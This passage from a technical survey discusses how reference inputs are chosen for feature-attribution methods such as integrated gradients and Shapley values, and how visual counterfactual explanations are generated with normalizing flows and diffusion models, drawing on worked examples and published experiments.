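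The plain gradient passed, but gradient times input and IG with an all-zero reference failed. IG passed when the reference was "black", defined as the smallest pixel value in the data, because that value moves with the shift. Deep Taylor decomposition failed with its root at zero, the case that corresponds to LRP.

In the three-pixel detector, shifting the input by −1 gives (0, −1, 0), and an added bias of 1 keeps the output at 2. The all-zeros reference now represents the white image, so the credits change from 1, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 0, even though the picture and the model's behaviour are the same.

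Next, they used a shift that varied from pixel to pixel in a checkered-box pattern. The black reference failed here too, because a uniform image of the smallest value no longer lines up with the shifted data, and the boxes appeared in the attribution maps. In a last experiment, they used a hand-drawn cat to work out a shift that would make gradient times input display the drawing. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. IG from zero, IG from black and the LRP version of deep Taylor decomposition all showed a cat as part of the explanation of a digit.

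One method, PatternAttribution, gave the same explanation under all the shifts. It is a form of deep Taylor decomposition that estimates each neuron's root from how the neuron's inputs vary together with its output across the training data. Adding a constant to every input doesn't change how they vary, so it doesn't change the explanation.

If the user shifts the reference along with the data, IG gives the same attributions under any constant shift, including the one with the cat, because the difference $x - x'$ and every slope on the line between $x$ and $x'$ stay the same. The references that failed were rules ("all zeros", "the smallest value") that users applied again to the recoded data. The test shows that zero does not in itself mean absence, which weakens Cui and Fan's case for zero as a default. Kindermans and colleagues say that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many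 of the methods, though not for every transformation. They worry most about sound and text, where people couldn't spot the error by looking.

### A word that means nothing

The problem is harder for text, which has no obvious equivalent of a black image. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as an embedding, a list of numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an embedding of all zeros. They admitted that it isn't a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a word's embedding would approach zero as its importance did.

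Later papers questioned the zero reference. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that IG showed no discernible pattern on a question-answering model, and speculates that the zero reference was the main cause. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) raises a related objection to the padding token, which fills up short texts. The token's embedding is untrained and may be all zeros, so it could happen to lie very close to a real word's embedding, which would distort the explanation. The paper prefers the mask token, which stands in for hidden words during training and should therefore be about equally close to all words.

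*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) checks both tokens against the near-zero rule. For sequences of 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding. For 10 tokens the figures were 0.48 and 0.97, and for a single token 1.36 and 1.40. The output with masks is therefore close to zero only for longer texts. This may be because the model learned to fill gaps in sentences, which differ from a text made up entirely of gaps.

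Integrated gradients gives no credit to parts of the input that are the same in the reference. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) use this to exclude the markers that open, separate and pad the text. They leave these markers unchanged in every reference they try for the words.

Not every model has a mask token, either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask as the IG reference for a model whose training inputs constantly included it, but points out that autoregressive models, which generate text by predicting the next token, have no trained equivalent. They never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Most large language models are autoregressive, so the usual advice about text references doesn't cover them.

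### Inputs unlike anything in training

Black rectangles, static and rows of zeros are all far from the data manifold, and training does not guarantee how a model will respond to them. IG also uses the gradients along the line from the reference to the input. Sarpong and Commey point out that a line from a zero reference starts outside the region the data cover, where training has not constrained the gradients. Saturation makes this worse because the large gradients then occur early on the line, while the image is still mostly reference. A large part of the credit can therefore come from the part of the line where the model is least tested.

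Models react to the values that replace the removed input. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain and colleagues blacked out parts of photographs and found that the model's outputs shifted towards unrelated classes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces their example of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, which labelled such pictures as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. It gave a wrong class whether they removed the most important regions, the least important ones or a random selection. Black squares in a grid look like a crossword, so blacking out regions had added information to the pictures.

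The bias also made explanations worse. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, which scores features by fitting a simple model to predictions on partly erased inputs, and could not tell its explanations apart from random ones. They had more success with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and can process it with some patches left out. This is about as close to real missingness as an image model can get, but IG can't use it, because IG follows a line from a reference value to the actual value, and a dropped patch has no reference value.

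These experiments make it hard to assume that a model treats black as an absence of information. They don't measure how wrong IG's gradients are, because they use images with parts removed, whereas IG from black brightens the whole image evenly. The mask token may have the same problem, since *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) lists it with black pixels and zero embeddings among the replacements that cause missingness bias.

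### The Distill comparison and a later one

Sturmfels and colleagues published their comparison in Distill, an online journal, in 2020. They used each candidate reference to compute attributions for 1,000 correctly classified images on Inception V4. They then compared the maps by pixel-flipping, replacing the removed pixels with either the mean or a blurred version.

Uniform noise and samples of training images (covered in the next section) did better than most of the other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether uniform noise would benefit in the same way from a test that used noise. In a second test, they removed a growing box around the centre of each map. All the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map, whose centre is usually near the middle of the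 image, where objects in photographs tend to be.

It is hard to name a best reference because, even on a single score, the best one depends on the path a method follows from reference to input. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three references on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a score based on inserting and deleting pixels in order of attribution (higher is better). Ordinary IG scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with a constant image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred image. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, reversed that order, scoring 0.345 with zero, 0.325 with the average colour and 0.314 with blur. Guided IG, which follows a third path, did best with the average colour.

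### When absence is the evidence

Evidence can be the absence of something from the input, although the discussion so far has assumed that it is something present, which a suitable reference would lack. Geiger and colleagues describe medical examples. Oesophageal manometry records the pressure along the gullet while a patient swallows. A healthy swallow sends a wave of pressure downwards, but in some disorders the wave is missing and the recording shows low values. With a zero reference, $x_i - x'_i$ is then close to zero where the doctor would look. Similarly, a collapsed lung can appear on an X-ray as a missing lung boundary.

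For these patients, an input can meet one of the two original requirements without meeting the other. An empty recording has no signal in it, but it may resemble the disease, in which case its score for the disease need not be near zero. Geiger and colleagues define "basic missingness" by the score alone, as a near-neutral output for the class, and argue that this is too weak for medicine. It is too weak in general, since the doctored microscope would satisfy it.

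They also measured how much of IG's attribution fell outside the region annotated as diseased, on three kinds of medical image:

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Ones | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |

None of the four references does well, and none is best throughout. The manometry results also don't quite fit the argument about vanishing differences. By that argument, zeros should be the worst choice where disease shows up as low values, and ones among the best, but zeros came out ahead. This is likely because a reference of ones differs from every low value, including those in the quiet stretches of a recording where nothing is wrong, and so spreads credit over those stretches too. A reference therefore has to differ from the diseased values and also match the input where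 the patient is healthy, and no constant, blur or noise can be expected to match it there.

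## Reference inputs chosen to be neutral or typical

A reference input can be chosen because it is neutral or typical, even if it doesn't represent the absence of anything. An input is neutral if the model's output for it favours no answer, and typical if it resembles the data. An input can have one property without the other. An image of static might get a neutral output but doesn't look like a photograph. An ordinary photograph of an elephant is typical, but its "elephant" score is far from neutral.

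### Which output is neutral?

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, takes the model's average output over the data, $f_0 = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, as neutral. This is the best constant prediction of the model's outputs in mean squared error. Attributions measured from $f_0$ explain why the output differs from the guess one would make without seeing the input.

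Another candidate is an equal probability for every class, which can reverse the sign of the total effect measured from the average prediction. Suppose a model's average predicted risk of a disease is 1%, and it predicts 20% for one patient. The attributions sum to +19 percentage points relative to the average, but −30 relative to 50%. A doctor who wonders why the model flagged this patient needs the comparison with the average, while the comparison with 50% suits someone who wonders why the model didn't diagnose the disease.

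The average also depends on the scale. For classifiers, Hentschel averages logits rather than probabilities, after subtracting each input's mean logit. If two patients have log-odds of −6 and 0, their risks are 0.2% and 50%. Their average risk is 25%, but their average log-odds of −3 corresponds to a risk of 5%.

After settling on a neutral output, one still has to choose an input. In a linear model, the average input would be an obvious choice because it has the average output, but in a nonlinear model its output generally differs from the average. Hentschel's example is $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, with independent standard normal features. The average output is 2, but the average input (0, 0) has an output of 1. The inputs with an output of 2 form the curve $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2 = 2$.

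The table shows attributions for the input (3, 0), whose output is 4, relative to several references. The function is a sum of one term in $x_1$ and one in $x_2$, so each feature's credit is the change in its own term for both IG and Shapley values.

| Reference | Output there | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Neutral point (1.62, 1.62) | 2 | 3.62 | −1.62 |
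| Neutral point (−0.62, −0.62) | 2 | 1.38 | 0.62 |
| 101 observed inputs with outputs near 2 | 2 on average | 2.56 | −0.56 |
| Whole population | 2 on average | 2 | 0 |

The two neutral points come from a 2021 proposal by Izzo, Lipani and colleagues to use a single neutral reference on the model's decision boundary, and to look for it among candidates indexed by one quantile. Putting both features at the same quantile here means setting $x_1 = x_2$, which gives two neutral points, and whether $x_2$ appears to have raised or lowered the output depends on which one is used. Hentschel objects that such a point may lie where there are hardly any data, and the averages he reports match the more remote of the two, (1.62, 1.62). The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which assumes that the output moves in one direction as each feature grows, because this function falls and then rises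 with $x_1$.

### Hentschel's neutral population and Shapley values

Hentschel proposes using many neutral references, all taken from the observed data. His procedure picks a fixed number of observations whose outputs are closest to $f_0$. It then slides this window of outputs up or down until the average output of the chosen observations is as close to $f_0$ as possible. The chosen observations serve as the "background", the term for a set of references in SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values.

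A Shapley value compares outputs on hybrids of the explained input and a reference $r$. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ take their values from $x$ and all the others take theirs from $r$. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, the credit of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

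The method starts from the reference and switches the features to their values in $x$ one at a time. A feature's credit is the change in the output when that feature is switched, averaged over all possible orders. The credits sum to $f(x) - f(r)$, as they do with IG.

The two methods can still differ, as they do for the neuron from the section on LRP, $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, with input (2, 1) and reference (0, 0). If $a$ switches first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and $b$ then raises it to 2. If $b$ switches first, the output stays at 0, and $a$ then raises it to 2. Averaging over the two orders gives credits of 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, while IG gave 4/3 and 2/3.

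With several references, $v(S)$ is the average output over the references, and each credit is the average of the corresponding single-reference credits. The credits sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output of the references. For Hentschel's neutral observations, this difference is $f(x) - f_0$, up to a small error that the software reports.

The last two rows of the table differ even though the whole population also has an average output of $f_0$. The population includes inputs with outputs far above and far below 2, and its average $x_2$ is 0, the same as in the explained input, so $x_2$ gets no credit. The observations with outputs near 2 tend to have a higher $x_2$, about 0.56 on average according to Hentschel's figures, so an $x_2$ of 0 gets a negative score. This is correct as a comparison with neutral cases, but a reader could easily misunderstand a negative score for an average value.

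Hentschel also tested the idea on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits and a network that classified 98.15% of the test images correctly. The average output of each set of references differed from neutral by 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the average training image, 0.27 for a random sample of 100 training images and 0.16 for his 100 selected images. Redrawing the random sample 1,000 times changed the attributions by about 10% of their typical size, and two draws shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels. His selection is deterministic, so its attributions didn't change.

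These results show that the procedure achieves what it optimises, but not that its explanations are more accurate. Using a black image as the reference is just as repeatable. The distance of 0.16 is for the average output, so individual images can be further from neutral. This matters when the classifier is confident, because few images may have near-neutral outputs. Hentschel acknowledges that the neutral region can be sparse, and that the hybrids may be unrealistic even when every reference is a real observation. For example, joining half of a 3 to half of an 8 doesn't produce a digit. A companion working paper, *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, applies the same principle to IG by averaging over neutral references.

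### A reference among predicted probabilities

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies only the output that the reference should produce. This output is the uniform distribution, in which each of the $C$ classes has probability $1/C$, and an algorithm finds an image that produces it.

The algorithm first computes a path from the model's prediction for $x$ to the uniform distribution. The square roots of the class probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares sum to 1. The path follows the shortest arc on this sphere between the points for the two distributions. If a two-class model is almost certain of its prediction, the probability of the predicted class is about 0.85 halfway along the arc, compared with 0.75 halfway along a straight line between the distributions.

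The algorithm then changes the image in small steps so that the model's predictions approximately follow this path. It adds up the gradients along the way, as IG does along a straight line. The attributions sum to the difference between the class's logit at $x$ and its logit at the final image, which is still a reference input even though the user didn't choose it.

Many images produce a nearly uniform prediction, and the search settings determine which of these images the search reaches. One setting penalises speckled changes to the image, which reduces the risk of ending at an adversarial example. Another limits the size of each step, which makes the sum of gradients more accurate but can leave the final prediction further from uniform. The user can also replace the uniform distribution, for example with a tie between two classes, or merge all classes except the one being explained. Martino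 and Tschiatschek call the merged version FRInGe-B and present these options as design choices.

They compared the method with ten others on ImageNet photographs and six networks. They used insertion and deletion, which restore or blur pixels in order of attribution, and Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which also checks that the size of the attributions matches the change in the model's confidence. BlurIG, one of the competitors, follows a path of increasingly blurred copies of the image. On ResNet-18, the results included:

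| Test | FRInGe | IG | BlurIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS, insertion (higher is better) | 0.597 | 0.443 | 0.577 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.492 | 0.415 | 0.563 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.178 | 0.096 |

FRInGe had the best average MAS insertion score of the eleven methods on five of the six networks. Of the ten other methods, BlurIG did best on ordinary insertion and deletion. Martino and Tschiatschek attribute this partly to the tests' use of blur.

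It is hard to tell how much of FRInGe's gain over IG comes from the neutral reference, because FRInGe also changes the path and smooths the image. Versions with the same neutral target but no smoothing had lower MAS and insertion scores, so at least part of the gain depends on the smoothing.

### Averaging over the training data

The usual way to make a reference typical is to draw it from the training data. A single training image would be an arbitrary choice, so expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, averages IG over many. With $D$ for the distribution of references, the attribution is

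$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right].$$

The formula averages over both references and positions $\alpha$ on the line. In practice, software draws a training sample and a random position together, computes the term in brackets, and averages over many draws. The attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over $D$, apart from sampling error.

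Averaging attributions over training images partly solves the problem that black pixels score zero against a black reference image. A pixel that matches one training image will differ from others, so it no longer has to score zero. But the positive and negative differences can cancel. In a linear model with slope $w_i$, the average of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i])$, which is the attribution from the average training image. A mid-grey pixel then scores zero if the average value at that position in the training data is also mid-grey.

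In standardised data, zero is already a typical reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that when climate data record deviations from the long-term average, an all-zeros input represents that average climate. Gradient times input then explains departures from normal conditions.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the possibility that using a distribution only postpones the problem, since the user has to choose $D$ instead of $x'$. Plausible choices include all training images, images from one hospital and images of healthy patients, and each gives a different explanation.

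### One climate prediction, four references

In climate science, that choice can correspond to a choice between research questions. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (*Carefully choose the baseline*, 2022) used 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. They trained a small network to take one simulation's temperature map for a year and predict the global mean temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. Averaging removes random fluctuations such as El Niño, so the network had to detect the warming caused by outside influences (mostly greenhouse gases) in a map that also contained fluctuations. Its average error on the ten simulations held back for testing was about 0.068°C.

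They then explained a single prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022 in one simulation, using four references:

| Reference map | Output there | Difference to explain | Regions with the most credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | almost 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
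| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With the zero map as the reference input, the attributions explain why the Earth isn't at freezing point, and the warm tropics and subtropics contribute most. This is true but of little use to someone studying climate change, and no map in the training data resembled the zero map. With the 1850–1880 map as the reference, the attributions show which regions led the network to identify 2022 as warmer than the early industrial period. The Himalayas are among the most important regions only in the second comparison.

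The 1850–1880 and 2025 maps also provide evidence about which regions the network doesn't rely on, because they differ from the 2022 map in places that get little credit. The high latitudes had warmed a great deal since 1850–1880 but contributed almost nothing. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect this is because temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of global warming. Similarly, the 2025 map had a strong El Niño-type pattern in the tropical Pacific that the 2022 map lacked, and the network correctly ignored it.

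For each reference, IG produced almost the same map as Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks. The choice of reference therefore mattered far more than the choice of method, although Mamalakis and colleagues caution that this network was simple and the task nearly linear.

They argue that classifiers have less need for several references, because the classes already provide the alternatives, and that a single reference containing no information should be enough. This is less convincing for a classifier with many classes, since "not a goldfinch" leaves many alternatives open.

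### Several comparisons in one map

The main objection to averaging is that it mixes the results of different comparisons. In the first section's model, $f = 2a + b$, one reference gave all the credit to $b$ and another gave all of it to $a$. Averaging the two gives each feature a credit of 1, which suggests that $a$ and $b$ contributed equally, though they didn't in either comparison.

Averaging attributions from different references can cancel effects with opposite signs. In the climate example, averaging over the 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 references would combine an attribution that sums to 1.3°C with one that sums to −2.6°C. The Himalayas matter a lot in both, but with opposite signs, so they would look less important in the average than in either attribution alone. With expected gradients on ImageNet, the references come from 1,000 classes, so a map for "goldfinch" averages comparisons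 with sharks, buses and other birds.

An average is appropriate when the question is about a population, such as why this patient's risk is higher than that of patients in general. Even then, the map doesn't show whether a moderate score comes from a moderate contribution in every comparison or a large one in a few.

Some researchers have kept the averaging but tried to choose better references. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, object that expected gradients often gives too much credit to the background of an image. They use only references that the model treats much like the input. Their method clusters all the training images by the model's logits, divides the input's cluster into smaller groups, and takes the image nearest the centre of each group as a reference. It then averages IG over these references.

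They motivate this with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With zero as the reference, IG gives the features credits of 2.5 and 3.5 at the input (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The ranking of the features reverses, even though the slopes are 3 and 1 at both inputs. If the reference lies in the same linear piece as the input, IG uses only that piece's slopes. With (3, 3) as the reference, the input (4, 4) gets credits of 3 and 1.

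This works because (3, 3) differs from (4, 4) by the same amount in both features. The reference (3.5, 1.5) is in the same piece but gives credits of 1.5 and 2.5, which reverses the ranking again. For real networks, the clusters are also only a rough substitute for linear pieces, which can be tiny, as Sixt and Landgraf showed.

Yang and colleagues report that their method consistently beat other path methods, including expected gradients, on ImageNet photographs with two classifiers. One of their measures was DiffID, the insertion-and-deletion score mentioned earlier, which they introduced in the same paper. References with similar logits leave little difference in output to explain. A map based on other goldfinch photographs can show why this goldfinch scored slightly higher or lower than those. It is less suited to showing why the model recognised a goldfinch at all, because features that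 all the photographs share will tend to get little credit.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, instead weight the references by how well they work for each input. For every reference $x^{(k)}$, they compute an IG map, mask pixels in order of attribution, and count how many they must mask to halve the model's score. The fewer pixels this takes, the larger the weight $w_k$:

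$$\mathrm{WG}_i(x) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{IG}_i(x; x^{(k)}), \qquad w_k \propto \frac{1}{\text{pixels needed to halve the score}} .$$

If one reference needs 100 pixels and another 300, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

Using 5 to 10 references per image, they compared this with expected gradients on six networks. The deletion score improved by 24% to 35%, for example from 0.045 to 0.029 on ResNet-50 (lower is better). Leaving out the worst references altogether made almost no further difference on most networks. The overlap between the map and the outline of the object increased by 7% to 17%, going by the averages in the paper. (For one network, VGG19, the paper claims a gain of 15.34%, but its averages of 0.427 and 0.457 amount to only 7%.)

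The deletion result is weak evidence because the method also uses a deletion test to give more weight to references whose maps do well at deletion, so it should do well on that measure. The overlap result doesn't have this problem, but it measures agreement with a human outline, and a model may rely on the background.

Attributions computed with weighted references still combine answers to different questions. They sum to $f(x) - \sum_k w_k f(x^{(k)})$, where the weights depend on $x$. Two photographs with the same output and the same set of references can therefore have attributions with different totals, because the references are weighted differently for each photograph.

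## What a counterfactual is and how one is generated

Most of the references discussed so far are fixed in advance or come from existing data, so they differ from the input being explained in many ways that are unrelated to the prediction. A counterfactual is specific to one input and ideally differs from it only in the features that change the model's decision.

### The nearest realistic input

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. Let $f$ be positive for inputs that the model assigns to the class in question, so that $f(x) > 0$. The counterfactual is then

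$$x^{\mathrm{cf}} = \arg\min_{u}\; d(x, u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(u) < 0 \ \text{ and } \ u \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the data manifold and $d$ is a distance along it.

The manifold is a way of making "realistic" precise. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and researchers assume that real images occupy only a thin, curved sheet, the manifold, within the space of all combinations. Moving along the sheet changes something meaningful, such as a pose or a hair colour, while moving off it adds noise. The distance between two images should also be measured along the sheet. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, give the example of a handwritten digit rotated by a few degrees, which should count as almost the same image even though many of its pixels change a lot.

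Strictly, the solution to the problem lies just across the decision boundary, where $f$ is practically zero. Such a counterfactual would also be a neutral reference, as defined in the previous section, and very nearly a root point for deep Taylor decomposition. Many generators go further past the boundary. Dombrowski and colleagues look for the closest realistic input that the model assigns to a chosen class with confidence above a threshold, which is 99% in most of their experiments.

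Software rarely solves the problem exactly. It usually minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for missing the desired output and one for distance from $x$. The user sets the weights, which determine how much similarity to $x$ to give up for a more decisive change in the output. This version goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the source of the loan example.

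### Adversarial examples

Without the condition $u \in \mathcal{M}$, the search tends to find adversarial examples. Suppose $f = x_1 + 10x_2$, and in real data $x_1$ varies widely while $x_2$ stays within about 0.01 of zero. At the explained input (1, 0), the output is 1. The nearest point where the output is zero is (0.990, −0.099), which is only about 0.1 away, but its $x_2$ is about ten times as far from zero as $x_2$ usually gets. The realistic point (0, 0) also has an output of zero, but it is about ten times as far from the input.

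Image classifiers have the same weakness, since training doesn't constrain their slopes off the manifold. In one of Dombrowski and colleagues' examples, a classifier labels a face "not blond". Following the gradient changes the image until the classifier confidently labels it "blond", but the two photographs look the same, and their difference resembles unstructured noise. Dombrowski and colleagues' counterfactual for the same face has lighter hair.

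### Real images of another class

A real photograph of a blond person is on the manifold and gets the right output, so it meets both conditions of the optimisation problem, but it is too far from the original image. Bender and colleagues point out that an arbitrary data point from across the boundary would not separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. The other person's face, clothes and background would all differ from the original, so we couldn't tell from the comparison that the classifier had responded to the hair.

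### Causal counterfactuals

The question "What would this man look like if he were older?" is about the world, not about a classifier. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels almost never determine the answer, no matter how many there are.

In their example, 40% of the old people in a dataset have grey hair and 20% of the young people do. We want to know how likely a young man without grey hair would be to have it if he were old. If age affects hair colour, and hair colour in youth doesn't predict hair colour in old age, the answer is 40%. If hair colour instead depends on some background factor that coincides with age in the data, making the man older would not change his hair, and the answer is 0. Both accounts fit the data perfectly.

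Knowing which features influence which others doesn't determine the answer either. Suppose age affects hair colour, and anyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old. The 20% who are grey when young then make up half of the 40% who are grey when old. The other half must come from the 80% who aren't grey when young, so a quarter of them turn grey. The answer is now 25%, again with the same data. Pan and Bareinboim prove that this ambiguity remains for every such image question, even with a complete diagram of the causal links.

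Counterfactual explanations avoid the problem because they concern the model, and anyone with access to the model can give it a changed image and observe the output. However, they don't support causal readings. A generated healthy X-ray can show what a model accepts as healthy, but not what the patient's chest would have looked like without the disease.

### Gradient ascent in a flow's latent space

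A search needs a description of the manifold to stay on it, and generative models provide one. A generative model is a network $g$ that turns a list of numbers $z$, the latent representation, into an image. In a normalizing flow, $g$ is invertible, so every image corresponds to exactly one $z$. Training adjusts the flow so that values of $z$ drawn at random from a bell curve produce images distributed like the real ones.

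Dombrowski and colleagues start by computing $z = g^{-1}(x)$ for the explained image. They then repeatedly change $z$ in the direction that raises the classifier's score $f_t$ for the target class:

$$z \leftarrow z + \lambda\, \frac{\partial f_t(g(z))}{\partial z},$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size. When the classifier's confidence passes the threshold, $g(z)$ is the counterfactual. If that hasn't happened after a fixed number of steps, the search has failed. The classifier and the flow can come from separate training runs, so one flow can serve many classifiers.

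The only difference from the adversarial search is that the steps are taken in $z$ instead of in pixels. To see why this matters, let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of $g$. For a small step, the chain rule gives the resulting change in the image as approximately

$$\Delta x \approx \lambda\, J J^{\top} \nabla f_t(x).$$

An ordinary gradient step would be $\lambda \nabla f_t(x)$. The flow therefore multiplies the gradient by $JJ^\top$, which shrinks it in some directions.

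In the two-feature example, a suitable flow is $g(z_1, z_2) = (z_1, 0.01 z_2)$, since $x_2$ varies by only about 0.01. The slopes of $f$ are 1 and 10, so an ordinary gradient step moves $x_2$ ten times as far as $x_1$. A latent step multiplies the slopes by $JJ^\top$, which leaves the first unchanged and scales the second by 0.0001, so $x_2$ moves a thousandth as far as $x_1$. The latent search ends at about (0.01, −0.001), close to the true counterfactual at (0, 0).

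Dombrowski and colleagues prove more generally that if a flow fits the data well, the factors in $JJ^\top$ for directions that lead off the manifold shrink to zero as the sheet of real data gets thinner. The latent values have a fixed spread, and a well-fitted flow maps nearly all of them into the thin sheet, so it must compress those directions.

They checked the result on data that lie along a helix in three-dimensional space, where one can calculate the distance to the manifold exactly. Over 1,000 searches, ordinary gradient ascent ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, and latent gradient ascent at 0.01.

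Real images required indirect tests. The counterfactuals turned fours into nines, dark hair into blond, and healthy chest X-rays into X-rays with an enlarged heart. A simpler, separately trained classifier assigned the new class to counterfactuals much more often than to adversarial examples. The real images closest to each counterfactual also belonged to the new class more often. This is good evidence that the changes are meaningful, though it is weaker for the X-rays, where the simpler classifier was only 70% accurate.

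The search does not explicitly penalize distance from the original image. Dombrowski and colleagues compared it with an earlier method by Joshi and colleagues that does. They found that a larger penalty made the images more similar to the originals, but the separate classifier was less likely to assign them to the target class. Keeping a counterfactual close to the original can therefore make the change less meaningful.

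Flows need a lot of memory because every layer must have as many dimensions as the image. Autoencoders need less because they compress the image into a shorter list of numbers and reconstruct it from that list, but some information is lost unless the training is perfect and the list has exactly the right length. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They have no built-in inverse, so a separate search must find a $z$ that approximately reproduces $x$. In one example, the reproduction didn't show the person's arm properly even before the search for a counterfactual began.

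### Diffusion models

More recent generators mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Adding noise to an image $x$ gives

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random static and $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ increases. A network learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To generate a new image, one starts with pure static and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time.

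A counterfactual should resemble $x$, so the process starts from a noisy version of $x$ rather than from pure noise. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues add noise up to step 100 of 200, which obscures the details but leaves much of the layout. They then remove the noise step by step, each time nudging the image to raise the classifier's probability for the target class while keeping the image close to the original. They measure closeness by the sum of absolute pixel differences, which favours large changes in a few places over small changes everywhere. In one of their examples, mashed potato becomes guacamole while the bowl holding it stays the same.

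They also asked 20 people to judge the results. The participants found the changes meaningful in 62.0% of the images, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two older methods. They found only 34.7% of the images realistic, so a good generative model evidently doesn't guarantee images that look real to people. One of the older methods scored higher on realism, at 52.2%, though its images often had little in common with the originals.

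### Guidance by the classifier or by a label

The nudge towards the target class can come from the classifier being explained or from the diffusion model itself. The two options look similar in the formulas that Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, set side by side. With $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ for the estimated noise and $\eta$ for the strength of the guidance, classifier guidance replaces the estimate by

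$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \eta \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\; \nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t),$$

where $p(c \mid x_t)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. Label guidance uses a diffusion model that has learned to take a class name or a text description as an extra input, and replaces the estimate by

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big].$$

The second formula doesn't include the classifier. Label guidance produces an image of what the diffusion model associates with the label, and someone still has to check whether the classifier's output changes. The two kinds of guidance differ most when a classifier relies on the wrong features. Bender and colleagues found that adding a beard could switch one "blond" classifier to "not blond". Guidance by that classifier can reveal its reliance on beards, whereas guidance by the label "not blond" would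 probably just darken the hair.

Augustin and colleagues therefore use a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that everything specific to the class comes from a classifier. But the gradients of ordinary classifiers are noisy, and with these gradients the process hardly changed the image. To address this, they take the gradient of a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, and rotate it if necessary until it is within 30° of the gradient of the classifier being explained.

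When Schrodi and colleagues removed the explained classifier from this procedure and let the second classifier guide it alone, the images looked much the same, probably because the denoising discards most of the explained classifier's noisy gradient and keeps the second classifier's smoother contribution. This is a serious problem for an explanation, since the features that change may be those of the second classifier rather than the explained one.

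Their own method uses label guidance only as a filter, to block changes rather than add them. At each location, it compares the direction of the classifier's gradient with that of label guidance and sets the gradient to zero if the angle between them is too large. For a standard ImageNet classifier, the filter improved FID, a measure of realism where lower is better, from 21.70 to 14.03, but the share of images whose classification changed fell from 98.4% to 83.1%.

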